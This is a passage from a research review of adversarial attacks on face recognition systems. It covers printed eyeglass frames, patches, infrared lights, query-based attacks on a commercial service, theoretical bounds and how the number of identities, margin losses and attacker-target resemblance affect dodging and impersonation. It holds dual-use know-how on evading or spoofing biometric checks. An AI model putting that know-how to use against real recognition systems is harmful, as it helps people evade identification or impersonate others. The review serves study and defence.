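which reaches its minimum of 1 when the target comes first. If the target was not among the three names, the score gave no direction at all. In that case the attack aimed at some other person first, in the hope that the target would appear among the three along the way.

The researchers tried four pairs of people, three times each. In two of the pairs, chosen to be difficult, the target was not among the three names returned for the original photograph. All twelve runs succeeded, and the four pairs took an average of 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so its limit did not prevent these attacks. The search was made easier because the service had only ten names to choose from and returned three of them with every answer. The pair that averaged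 25 queries may have succeeded within the first group of random glasses. In several pictures, randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition, which suggests that the service handled glasses badly in general. The researchers did not print any of these designs.

In the first of two other approaches, Kakizaki and Yoshida showed each of their classifiers the pictures they had made for the other one, and 22% to 38% of the impersonations still worked. When the classifiers could identify 10 people, the success rate was two to three and a half times the 10% expected by chance. With 100 people, it was 28% to 38%, compared with 1% expected by chance, which is much stronger evidence that the attack transfers between classifiers. Both classifiers had learned the same people from the same collection, an advantage that an outside attacker might not have.

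They then trained a substitute to copy the attacked classifier's answers and kept updating it as the attack developed. On the 100-person list, this raised average success to 82–89% for VGG16 and 69–73% for ResNet50. The method must query the attacked classifier again in every round of training, and they report 200,000 rounds. A limit on queries would therefore make this attack far harder. The search on Face++ needed so few queries that only a very strict limit would hinder it.

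Attacks transfer even less often when the glasses are printed and worn. Cohen and Sharif tested glasses made for one infrared model against the others. Between versions of LightCNN that covered all the people, dodging carried over in 69% to 100% of digital attempts but in 23% to 63% of pictures with worn glasses. Impersonation carried over in 25% to 67% of digital attempts and 0% to 37% of pictures with worn glasses. Between LightCNN and ResNeSt, which differ in architecture, no impersonation with worn glasses carried over in either direction. They did not design their attack to transfer and expect that better methods would raise these rates.

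### Few wearers, quiet rooms and older networks

The same three people wore the glasses in the 2016 and 2019 tests, and three wore them in 2023, so at most six people wore them in total. Pictures of one person in one pair of glasses mostly succeed or fail together, so the samples are effectively smaller than the number of pictures suggests. In the infrared study, 12 of the 18 impersonations worked in all ten pictures and two worked in none. The mean success rate of 77.77% has a margin of error of about 6 points if the 180 pictures are treated as independent trials, but about 19 points (roughly 59% to 97%) if the 18 impersonations are the units. Even that range is too narrow, since the same three people account for all 18 impersonations. The high dodging rates are more reliable because they hold for nearly every wearer and network in the three studies.

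The wearers also stood at a fixed distance or in the centre of the picture, moved only their heads, and posed in rooms without daylight. These conditions are closer to those at a door with a camera than to those on a street. Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an attacker under street surveillance could control neither the lighting nor the distance. The lamp experiment of 2019 varied only the lighting, over a moderate range. None of the results establishes how well the glasses would work on a person walking past a camera outdoors.

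The figures for classifiers with a fixed list of names date from 2016 to 2019 and describe networks built on VGG, OpenFace and ResNet50. Estimating how often attacks succeed against a classifier built today would require new measurements.

Newer attacks do not necessarily succeed more often. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) trained a generator that produces a patch for any chosen target in a single pass, without a new search for each person. They tested it on systems that compare embeddings and counted an impersonation as successful when the similarity to the target exceeded a set threshold. The patches succeeded in 54% of attempts on ResNet50 and 27% on FaceNet. In their comparison with earlier attacks, the eyeglass method had a success rate of only 9.1%, far below the rates its inventors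 measured on their own classifiers.

Even the 27% needs some care, because on average the patched face was still more similar to the attacker's own face than to the target's. On FaceNet, the patch raised average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but similarity to the attacker fell only from 75% to 69%. FaceNet's accuracy dropped from 98% to 76%. The most dramatic figure Claudel and colleagues report, a fall in average retrieval precision from 90% to 0.4%, comes from a system that recognises pedestrians by their whole bodies, so it is not evidence about face recognition.

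## Does a larger number of identities make attacks easier?

The classifiers in these experiments could name between 10 and 2,622 people. The question needs separate answers for dodging and impersonation. An attacker who wants to dodge recognition can use any wrong name, and a longer list has more of them. An attacker who wants to impersonate a specific person needs that person's name to score higher than every other name on the list, so a longer list means more names to outscore.

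### What one extra person changes

Suppose a classifier can identify only Anna and Beth, and an attacker alters Anna's photograph in a direction that lowers Anna's score and raises Beth's. After a change of size $t$, Anna's score is $5 - t$ and Beth's is $t - 1$. The scores are equal at $t = 3$, and beyond that the classifier identifies the photograph as Beth, so dodging and impersonation succeed together.

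Adding a third person, Cora, whose score stays at 3, makes dodging easier because Anna falls behind Cora at $t = 2$. It makes impersonation harder because Beth does not overtake Cora until $t = 4$.

The same holds for any classifier if adding a person leaves its existing scores unchanged. Each existing person's region then shrinks or stays the same. The smallest change that moves an image out of Anna's region therefore cannot get larger, and the smallest change that moves it into Beth's region cannot get smaller. In practice, though, adding a person means retraining at least the final stage, which changes all the scores, so neither effect is guaranteed.

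### A limit that holds for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that under certain assumptions no classifier can keep most pictures far from a boundary, and that the limit tightens as the number of classes grows. They assume that the pictures come from a generator $g$, which turns a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers into a picture. Each number comes from a standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth, meaning that similar lists give similar pictures:

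$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega(\|z - z'\|_2)$$

The modulus of continuity $\omega$ limits how much a picture can change when $z$ moves by a given distance. The classifier can be of any kind.

Since the classifier names every picture, it also divides the space of $z$ into $K$ regions, one per person. Let $P(C_i)$ be the share of pictures that it assigns to person $i$, and let $r(x)$ be the smallest change that turns picture $x$ into another generated picture with a different name. Then

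$$P(r(x) \le \eta) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(\Phi\big(a_i + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\big) - \Phi(a_i)\Big), \qquad a_i = \Phi^{-1}\big(1 - P(C_i)\big)$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $a$. Real attackers need not restrict themselves to pictures that the generator can produce. This can only make their task easier, so the limit applies to them as well.

The proof rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region of the space contains a share $\Phi(a)$ of the points, then extending it by a distance $t in every direction gives a region that contains at least $\Phi(a + t)$. A region with a flat boundary grows the slowest and ends up with exactly this share. Fawzi and colleagues start with the region of everybody except person $i$ and extend it. The added points are pictures of person $i$ that lie within $t$ of a wrong name. Adding up these gains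 over all $K$ people gives the sum in the formula.

In the simplest case $\omega(t) = t$, so a picture changes by at most the distance that $z$ moves, and every person has an equal share $1/K$ of the pictures. Setting the right-hand side to one half gives an upper limit on the median distance to any other person:

$$\eta_{\text{dodge}} = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2K}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

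With ten people this is 1.645 − 1.282, or about 0.36.

### The distance to one chosen person

The same inequality also limits the distance to a single target. Beth's region contains a share $1/K$ of the pictures. Extend it until it covers half of them, and the distance needed is at most

$$\eta_{\text{target}} = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

| People on the list | Limit on the median distance to any other person | Limit on the median distance to one chosen person |
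|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
| 143 | 0.24 | 2.46 |
| 2,622 | 0.19 | 3.37 |

These values were calculated for this report. The paper plots the first limit as a curve and does not cover chosen targets. The first row contains a zero because, with only two people, half of all pictures already belong to the target. Counting only pictures of other people changes the last column to 0.67, 1.41, 2.47 and 3.37.

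As the number of people grows, the limit for dodging slowly falls and the limit for impersonation slowly rises. Between 10 and 2,622 people, the limit for dodging roughly halves and the limit for impersonation grows by a factor of 2.6. With a million people, the limit for dodging would still be 0.14. For scale, a vector of 100 standard normal numbers has a typical length of about 10.

An attack is easier if the attacker would accept any of several targets. The inequality applies to any region, including one that belongs to a group of people. With 2,622 people on the list and ten acceptable targets, the limit drops from 3.37 to 2.67. If a door opens for a tenth of the people on the list, the limit is 1.28 regardless of the list's length.

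### What the limits leave open

An upper limit does not predict how robust a given network is, because the network can be far less robust than the limit allows. For example, if a classifier cuts the space into ten parallel slices with equal shares of the pictures, the median distance to the nearest boundary is about 0.09, a quarter of the limit for ten people. With three or more people, no classifier can reach the limit, because every person's region would need a single flat boundary, and a space can't be divided into three or more such regions.

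Measured distances are even smaller than the theorem's limit. Fawzi and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten object categories, and expressed each perturbation as a fraction of the typical length of a picture. According to the theorem, at least a quarter of the pictures must have a harmful perturbation no larger than 0.10. On an ordinary network, a perturbation of 0.0002, 500 times smaller, was enough for a quarter of them. Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, raised this to 0.002. The factor of two between the limits for 10 and 2,622 people is minor compared with these gaps, and real networks could follow a different trend without ever exceeding the limit.

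The assumptions also fit a growing list of people rather badly. The calculation keeps the generator fixed and divides the same pictures into more and more regions. Adding a person to a face classifier also adds new pictures, so the space may widen as the list grows. Faces also form separate groups, with no real person halfway between Anna and Beth. The theorem allows for such gaps only by letting $\omega$ start above zero, which loosens the limit.

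### An earlier bound that weakens with more classes

Fawzi and colleagues point out that an earlier bound behaves in the opposite way, with a lower probability of fooling the classifier when there are more classes. It comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, who studied attackers restricted to a random subspace, a randomly chosen set of $m$ directions out of the $d$ directions in which a picture can change. For classifiers with flat boundaries, such an attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker. This holds with a probability above

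$$1 - 2(L+1)\delta$$

where $L$ is the number of classes and $\delta$ is a small number that also sets how precise the factor is. With $\delta = 0.001$, the guaranteed probability is 97.8% for 10 classes and 71.2% for 143. For 2,622 classes the expression is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

This is a weaker guarantee, not evidence that longer lists are safer. The 2016 bound compares two distances and puts no limit on the shorter one. A smaller $\delta$ also restores the guarantee at little cost when $m$ is large. The eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues covered 6.5% of the picture, or roughly 9,800 of its 150,528 colour values. For a random subspace of that size and 2,622 classes, the formulas still give 95% certainty that the perturbation must be between 3.8 and 4.1 times as long as without the restriction. (Frames across the eyes are not a random subspace, so the real factor could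 be quite different.)

### Three experiments with two to ten classes

Three studies varied the number of classes directly, though none of them used faces. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs and changed only the labels. They kept one category fixed, for example dogs, and labelled everything else in increasing detail. The first network learned "dog" and "other", the next "dog", "cat" and "other", and so on up to all ten categories. They then tested every network on whether a picture shows a dog. An attack succeeded if it made the network classify a dog as something else or another object as a dog. The researchers used adversarial training for all the networks and repeated the experiment with 20 random orders of the categories.

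More labels made the networks less robust. Reducing the labels from ten to six improved robustness only a little, but reducing them further to four or two improved it considerably. On clean pictures, networks trained without attacks were slightly better at the dog question when they had learned more labels.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one network on the digits 0 and 1, another on 0 to 2, and so on up to all ten, and attacked each with the fast gradient sign method. Robustness fell as the number of digits rose, both when they used all the available pictures, so that the training set grew with each digit, and when they kept the training set at 10,000 pictures in total.

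Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, also added classes one at a time, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of photographed house numbers). They used four attacks, including projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The attacks failed on a smaller share of pictures as the number of classes grew, with some random variation.

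| Study | Training pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures | Order of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | The same throughout | Slight differences | 20 random orders |
| Li and colleagues | Growing, or 10,000 in total | Intended to be similar | One fixed order |
| Sun and colleagues | Growing | Scored only pictures that were correct before the attack | One fixed order |

A serious weakness of the study by Sun and colleagues is that the training set grew along with the number of classes. When they enlarged the training set without adding classes, robustness first fell and recovered only after they had added large numbers of artificial pictures. Some of the decline they attribute to the number of classes could therefore come from the additional data. The two series by Li and colleagues partly address this weakness for handwritten digits. In the first, the number of pictures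 per digit stays about the same. In the second, the total stays the same and the number per digit falls from 5,000 to 1,000. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the same trend in both.

Both studies also add the digits in a single fixed order, so the later networks may do worse because the added digits resemble earlier ones, not because there are more of them. The number of classes also affects accuracy by chance, since a network that an attack reduces to random guessing still classifies half the pictures correctly with two classes, but only a tenth with ten.

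The design by Qian and colleagues avoids both problems, but of the three it is the least like a growing list of people. It adds no new pictures, and dogs make up a tenth of the data throughout. The impersonation limit grows because the target's share of the pictures shrinks, and this design removes that effect. The other two studies counted any wrong answer as a success. So none of the three measures how hard it is to reach one chosen class as the list grows.

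Qian and colleagues also applied their finding by training ten networks, each of which recognised only one category, and choosing the category with the highest score. Against projected gradient descent with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.5% with ResNet-18 and from 47.4% to 55.4% with a smaller network. However, splitting a task into parts with fewer classes does not always improve robustness. A two-stage classifier, which first separated animals from objects and then chose among six animals or four objects, was less robust than a single network with ten classes.

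### From ten classes to a thousand

Results with ten classes do not justify a linear extrapolation to thousands. Qian and colleagues found almost all of the effect below six labels. The theoretical limit for dodging also changes more slowly as classes are added, falling from 0.67 with two classes to 0.48 with four and 0.36 with ten. If real networks behave in the same way, going from 10 people to 2,622 could matter less than going from two to four.

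Larger collections allow a rough check. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reports certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly and provably still would after any perturbation up to a fixed size. That size was an $\ell_2$ norm of 36/255, about 0.14, and the networks had nearly the same design.

| Collection | Classes | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | Certified share of the correct answers |
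|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 81.3% | 66.9% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 55.2% | 38.3% | 69% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 44.6% | 30.6% | 69% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 77% |

Certified accuracy drops by almost 29 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but about three quarters of that drop is a loss of ordinary accuracy. The last column, calculated from the two before it, excludes this loss. Its values do not fall steadily as the number of classes grows, since the value for 1,000 classes is higher than the value for 100.

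Neither comparison isolates the number of classes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but only 600 per class, compared with 6,000 in CIFAR-10. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many colour values as CIFAR pictures, so a perturbation of the same $\ell_2$ length changes each value by a seventh as much on average. This probably makes the ImageNet result look better than it otherwise would. The certification paper nevertheless concludes from its own analysis of ImageNet that certified accuracy becomes harder to improve as the number of classes grows.

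Some of that difficulty may come from the training method. With many classes, the wrong class closest to a picture keeps changing during training, so a loss that concentrates on one wrong class at a time always lags behind these changes. The certification paper introduces a loss that takes all the wrong classes into account at once. On the networks in the table's family, its gains in certified accuracy over an older loss were small but grew with the number of classes, from 0.1 points with 10 classes to 0.5 with 100 and 1.5 with 200.

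Results are also mixed for attacks without access to the weights. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) compares several such attacks. SimBA needed more noise when there were fewer classes, but HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack needed much less noise on the CIFAR collections than on ImageNet, which has more classes. Image size could explain the difference between CIFAR and ImageNet, since the same average change per colour value makes a larger total perturbation in a larger picture.

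### Lists of 10, 143 and 361 faces

In the 2019 eyeglass attack with the tight colour limit, when the list grew from 10 to 143 people, dodging success rose by 16 points on the VGG classifier and 42 on OpenFace, while impersonation success fell by 7 and 2 points respectively. This is the pattern the theory suggests.

However, the scoring rule could have produced part of this result, because a dodge required the true person's probability to fall below 0.01. If an attack made the network assign everyone on the list the same probability, that probability would be 0.10 with 10 people and 0.007 with 143, so the attack would count as a dodge only on the longer list. The 0.92 threshold for impersonation is harder to meet on a longer list because more names share the remaining probability.

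The infrared systems of Cohen and Sharif had no such thresholds. In digital attacks, the success rate of impersonation fell steadily, by about 8 points in total, as the list grew from 10 to 361 people, while dodging always succeeded. With worn glasses, impersonation worked best on the longest list and worst with 100 people, so there was no consistent trend, but those rates come from only three wearers. The CelebA classifiers for 10 and 100 people add little evidence, because the attacks on them were also trained differently.

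A cleaner test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could keep one feature extractor, as Sharif and colleagues did in 2016, and train a new final stage for random lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 people. They could then attack the same photographs under the same limits and record only which name the classifier ranks first. Repeating this with many random lists would separate the effect of the number of people from the effect of who they are.

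### Do other people lie between attacker and target?

When impersonation using frames succeeded in only 91.67% of attempts with 2,622 people, Sharif and colleagues suspected that other people's regions lay between some attackers and their targets. This happens in the example with Cora, who leads from $t = 2$ to $t = 4$. In the classifier with ten parallel slices, a picture in the first slice has to pass through eight others to reach the last, a distance of at least 2.56.

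The regions a classifier assigns to two people may share no boundary, but this is not inevitable. The 2016 analysis by Fawzi and colleagues includes a condition in a theorem for classes whose boundary with the picture's class is absent or far away, but it does not count such classes in a real network. In a space with many dimensions, thousands of regions can all touch one another. For $K$ people, if the final stage receives at least $K - 1$ features and the weights for different people are independent enough, every pair of people has an embedding at which those two tie for first place. VGG networks commonly have 4,096 features at this point, more than enough for 2,622 people. Even then, the shortest route from a particular photograph of Anna to Beth's region may pass through Cora's.

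Crossing another person's region does not in itself stop the attack. The impersonation loss depends on the target's probability, no matter who has the highest probability, and its gradient pushes each rival's score down in proportion to that rival's probability. At $t = 3$ in the example, Cora has a probability of 0.58 and Anna and Beth have 0.21 each, so the attack pushes hardest against Cora. Success depends on whether the target's region is within reach and whether the search finds a way there.

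The whole-face attack always reached its target on the same classifier, so whatever lay between attackers and targets did not stop an attack that could change every pixel. Attacks failed only when they were confined to the frames, so the small area explains at least part of the failures. The target's region may also be smaller when the list of identities is long. This alone raises the impersonation limit from 1.28 to 3.37, whether or not other identities lie between the attacker and the target.

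The infrared study provides better evidence that third parties can block impersonation. On the model with 361 people, impersonation succeeded almost 7 percentage points more often when the objective also reduced similarity to the closest competitors. Competitors evidently blocked some attacks, although the attacker's own identity may often have been one of them. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by finding the point between the original picture and the attacked one where attacker and target have equal scores, and checking whether a third person scores higher there. The five failures in 60 attempts are weak evidence of a real difference. Even if the attempts were independent, two equally effective attacks would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time by chance.

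## Why does it matter that some people look alike?

A list of ten people that includes identical twins may be easier to attack than a list of a thousand people who look nothing alike. A longer list puts more boundaries around Anna's region, but an attacker who wants to dodge recognition only needs to cross the nearest one. The distance to that boundary depends on whom the network treats as most similar to her.

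### The margin between two people

The final stage of a typical identity classifier is linear. It has a weight vector $w_k$ for each person and computes that person's score as $z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$, where $f$ is the embedding and $b_k$ is a constant. Sharif and colleagues also describe the layer they trained for their classifiers as a set of linear classifiers applied to the features.

Suppose an attack moves the embedding by $v$. Anna's lead over Beth then changes by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot v$. The lead shrinks fastest if $v$ points from Anna's weight vector towards Beth's, and in that direction each unit of distance costs Anna $\|w_a - w_b\|$. Beth therefore draws level after a distance of

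$$M_{ab} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

The margin for dodging is the smallest of these distances over everyone else on the list. The margin for impersonating Beth is at least $M_{ab}$, but it can be larger because Beth's score must also exceed the scores of all the others.

The formula becomes simpler if all weight vectors have length 1, the constants are zero, and Anna's embedding lies exactly on her own vector. If $\beta$ is the angle between Anna's and Beth's vectors, Anna scores 1 and Beth scores $\cos\beta$. The margin is the difference in scores, $1 - \cos\beta = 2\sin^2(\beta/2)$, divided by the length of the difference between the vectors, $2\sin(\beta/2)$, which gives $\sin(\beta/2)$. The embeddings of real photographs rarely lie exactly on the vector, so the last column shows the case where Anna's embedding is turned 10° towards Beth's vector.

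| Angle between Anna's and Beth's vectors | Margin on Anna's own vector | Margin after a turn of 10° towards Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 30° | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 10° | 0.09 | none, the classifier already reports Beth |

If everyone else's vector is at right angles to Anna's, her margin is 0.71, whether the list has nine other people or 2,621. Replacing one of them with a lookalike at 30° cuts it to 0.26. In this geometric view, a longer list harms Anna only by making it more likely that somebody on it resembles her. An ordinary variation in pose or lighting also removes a much larger share of her margin when she has a lookalike. The turn of 10° removes about a fifth of the margin when the nearest other vector is at 90°, but two thirds when it is at 30°.

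In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) measured these angles in a network they had trained on about 10,000 people. With ordinary softmax training on vectors of length 1, the angle between a person's weight vector and its nearest neighbour averaged 69.66°, which corresponds to a margin of 0.57. Crowding alone would not bring the vectors this close. If 10,000 vectors pointed in random directions in the network's 512 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would typically be about 80° away, and even with 100 million vectors it would still be about 76° away. The vectors may be closer than that because some people really do look alike, or because the network uses some of its dimensions much more than others. The average doesn't show how close the closest pairs are, and those pairs matter most to an attacker.

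### Distance in the embedding and distance in the picture

An attacker changes pixels, and the network turns that change into a movement of the embedding. For small changes, the distance in the picture is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{z_a - z_b}{\|\nabla_x (z_a - z_b)\|_2}$$

The numerator is still Anna's lead over Beth, but the denominator now includes how far the embedding moves per unit of change in the picture. Suppose this rate, in the direction of the boundary, is 0.1 for one network and 1 for another. The lookalike's margin of 0.26 then corresponds to a pixel change of length 2.6 in the first network and 0.26 in the second.

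Two networks can place the same people at the same angles to each other and still differ tenfold in robustness. Within a single network, a dissimilar person can be an easier target than a similar one if small changes to the image move the embedding far toward that person.

### What margin losses change

Ordinary softmax training separates people only as far as it must to give the right person a high probability. A margin loss makes the task harder during training, so that the network has to leave a gap. ArcFace, the loss that Deng and colleagues introduced, scales all embeddings and weight vectors to a fixed length, so that only angles matter, and adds a penalty $m$ to the angle of the correct person. If $\gamma_k$ is the angle between the embedding and person $k$'s vector, and $y$ is the correct person, the loss is

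$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\gamma_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\gamma_y + m)} + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{s\cos\gamma_k}}$$

with a scale $s$ of 64 and a penalty $m$ of 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. Under this penalty, Anna comes first only if her picture is at least 28.6° closer to her own vector than to anybody else's. Any picture that meets this condition has a margin of at least $\sin(14.3°)$, or 0.25, however much the two people look alike. If two people's vectors are less than 28.6° apart, no picture can meet it, so training has to push the vectors apart. However, this minimum applies only to training pictures that meet the condition. A new photograph of Anna can still land close to a boundary.

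Deng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the people in the training set and on new people from LFW.

| Average angle | Ordinary softmax | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Training people: picture to the person's own centre | 50.5° | 38.5° |
| Training people: centre to the nearest other centre | 59.2° | 65.8° |
| New people: picture to the person's own centre | 34.0° | 28.1° |
| New people: centre to the nearest other centre | 65.6° | 66.6° |

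For new people, ArcFace moved pictures of the same person about 6° closer to their centre but moved neighbouring people only 1° further apart. It evidently does more to reduce the variation between Anna's photographs than to separate Anna from Beth.

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether any of this makes attacks harder. They trained the same network design with five losses and searched for the smallest change that reversed each network's decision on a pair of LFW pictures. The table gives the median change for their strongest attack, as a root mean square over all colour values on the 0–255 scale.

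| Training loss | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no margin | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SphereFace | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| AM-Softmax | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| CosFace | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ArcFace | 0.81 | 0.62 |

A change of less than one colour step was enough to fool the system in every case. ArcFace required a 4% larger change than softmax for dodging and a 13% smaller one for impersonation, so the larger gap between embeddings gave no general protection against changes to pixels. Some of the differences probably come from the acceptance thresholds. The ArcFace and CosFace systems accepted pairs that were further apart than the softmax system did, which makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. Yang and colleagues conclude that the design of the network matters more than the loss. They tested systems that compare two pictures, so the figures may differ for a classifier with a fixed list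 of names.

*Ghost Attack* (2026), by contrast, states that ArcFace's better separation between identities makes attacks harder. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), every ArcFace-trained model except GhostFaceNet resisted the attack completely, while VGG-Face failed to recognise the person in 96% of cases at its most permissive threshold. Those models differ in more than their loss, so the comparison by Yang and colleagues is better evidence about the loss itself. Both results could still be right, because interference gives an attacker much coarser control than editing pixels does. A wide gap between embeddings may stop a crude disturbance but not one calculated from the network's gradients. *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) also found that ArcFace models were highly vulnerable to attackers posing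 as somebody else.

### Easy and hard pairs among 2,622 people

*Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (Li, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on individual pairs. Li and colleagues attacked the VGG-Face classifier with 2,622 names. The whole-face attack of Sharif and colleagues always reached its target on this classifier when the size of the change was not limited. Li and colleagues instead recorded how much noise each impersonation needed, again as a root mean square in colour steps, and judged that people can easily see noise above 2 steps.

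Starting from one photograph of Michael Crichton, the attack needed 0.88 steps to impersonate A.J. Buckley, 1.65 for Adam Buxton and 2.26 for Boris Kodjoe. Li and colleagues then paired four pale-skinned men with ten targets each. Three of the ten targets illustrate the range:

| Attacker | Noise needed for target 1 | Noise needed for target 5 | Noise needed for target 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.55 | 1.89 | 3.15 |
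| B | 2.12 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| C | 2.14 | 1.63 | 5.96 |
| D | 2.75 | 1.54 | 1.78 |

All four attackers could impersonate target 5 with less than 2 steps of noise, but none could do so for target 1. Li and colleagues suggest that a difference in gender may explain this. Target 8 was among the easier targets for attacker D, but attacker C needed more than three times as much noise. This supports Sharif and colleagues' conjecture that some targets are difficult for particular people to impersonate. The difficulty can depend on the combination of attacker and target.

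Attackers also differ in how many people they can imitate. Li and colleagues had three attackers try to imitate everyone else on the list with at most 2 steps of noise. Abbie Cornish succeeded for 58% of the targets, Aaron Yoo for 17.7% and A.R. Rahman for 6.5%. For randomly chosen attackers and targets, the average success rate was 39.9%, and it dropped to 10.4% with a limit of 1.5 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that Cornish did well because she is white, like most people in the VGGFace collection, which would give her more close neighbours. Three attackers are too few to confirm this.

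These noise levels apply to single photographs. When Li and colleagues required one perturbation to make the classifier identify two photographs of the attacker as the target, the success rate at 2 steps fell from 39.9% to 2.28%. With three photographs, it fell to 0.6%. A small perturbation may still exist for each photograph, but an attacker in front of a camera cannot choose a new one for every frame. An attack that is easy for a given attacker and target in a digital test may therefore be hard in practice.

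### How success falls with the starting distance

In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) grouped victims by how similar they already were to the attacker. Their attack shines small infrared lights onto the attacker's face from under the peak of a cap. People nearby can't see the light, but many cameras record it as purple spots. They attacked FaceNet, set to accept a match when the squared distance between embeddings was below 1.242.

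For the large test, Zhou and colleagues simulated the lights on photographs of three attackers and used people from LFW as victims. The angles below follow from the distances because FaceNet's embeddings have length 1.

| Squared distance before the attack | Angle between the embeddings | Success rate for the three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 68° to 73° | 73% to 76% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 73° to 77° | 47% to 48% |
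| 1.55 to 1.7 | 77° to 81° | 14% to 19% |

The starting distance mattered far more than the identity of the attacker. For each of the three attackers, the lights reduced the squared distance by about 0.23 on average, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that an attacker who starts below 1.45 can expect to succeed. This is partly because a more distant victim requires a larger reduction, but it still shows that small differences in initial resemblance can decide the result. The paper's success rate of over 70% applies only to the most similar group, and the researchers did not test victims beyond 1.7. The four victims in their live tests also came from the most similar group, so those tests reveal little about a victim chosen at random.

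The starting distance also helps to explain why the patches made by Claudel and colleagues succeeded twice as often on ResNet50 as on FaceNet. The patch raised average similarity to the target by only 11 percentage points on ResNet50, far less than on FaceNet. But attacker and target were already 66% similar on ResNet50 before the attack, compared with 18% on FaceNet. The targets had no special resemblance to the attackers, since ResNet50 placed all faces closer together and even random strangers were 68% similar. Only two networks were compared, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

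Choosing a similar person helps with other methods too. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) studied images that combine two people's identities so that both people match the image. One version of the attack had about a 66% chance of success with a random partner, and about 77% when the partner came from the more similar half of the population.

### Sex, age and ethnicity

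Researchers often use demographic groups as a stand-in for resemblance. Li and colleagues had 100 young white men impersonate each other, then impersonate 100 young white women, 69 young black men and 100 older white men. With noise limited to 1.5 steps, 25.65% of attacks among the young white men succeeded, about two and a half times the rate for random pairs. With a limit of 2 steps, about 40% of attacks succeeded when the target differed in sex or age, and 31.85% when the target differed in skin colour.

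Li and colleagues infer that VGG-Face relies more on colour than on shape or texture. Their experiment does not isolate colour, because the groups differ in other features and probably in how many similar people the network saw during training. Repeating the attacks on greyscale photographs with a network trained on greyscale would test the inference better. All the attackers in these four comparisons were young white men, so the results don't show whether a black attacker would have the same difficulty with white targets.

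Smaller studies give conflicting results on how much group membership matters. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022), impersonation succeeded when attacker and victim shared attributes such as race, gender and facial hair. The results for the printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues show no such pattern. In most pictures, a white man passed as Milla Jovovich and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man. When that Middle Eastern man was the attacker, he rarely passed as Clive Owen. The woman also had difficulty passing as her other target, Colin Powell. (The paper lists Powell, who was Black, as white.) Across the six pairs, the mean success rate was 72% for targets of the same sex and 64% for the others, a difference that a single pair could reverse.

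In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), 25 people tried to impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson using patterns of projected light. The attack succeeded for 23 of them on FaceNet and 21 on SphereFace. It is unlikely that so many of them resembled him, so a strong attack can evidently overcome a lack of resemblance, at least for some targets. These patterns could change colours much more than the faint noise that Li and colleagues allowed, which may be why resemblance mattered less.

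*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports success rates by gender and race for attacks among ten celebrities. Attacks within one gender succeeded more often than attacks across genders, and the lowest rate for any gender pairing was 23%, for men posing as women. The rate was 62% among white celebrities and also among South Asian ones, but at most 29% in any pairing that involved a Black celebrity, even when both were Black. Only two of the celebrities were South Asian, so their 62% comes from a single pair, tested in both directions, and the paper describes its racial groups as too small for meaningful conclusions.

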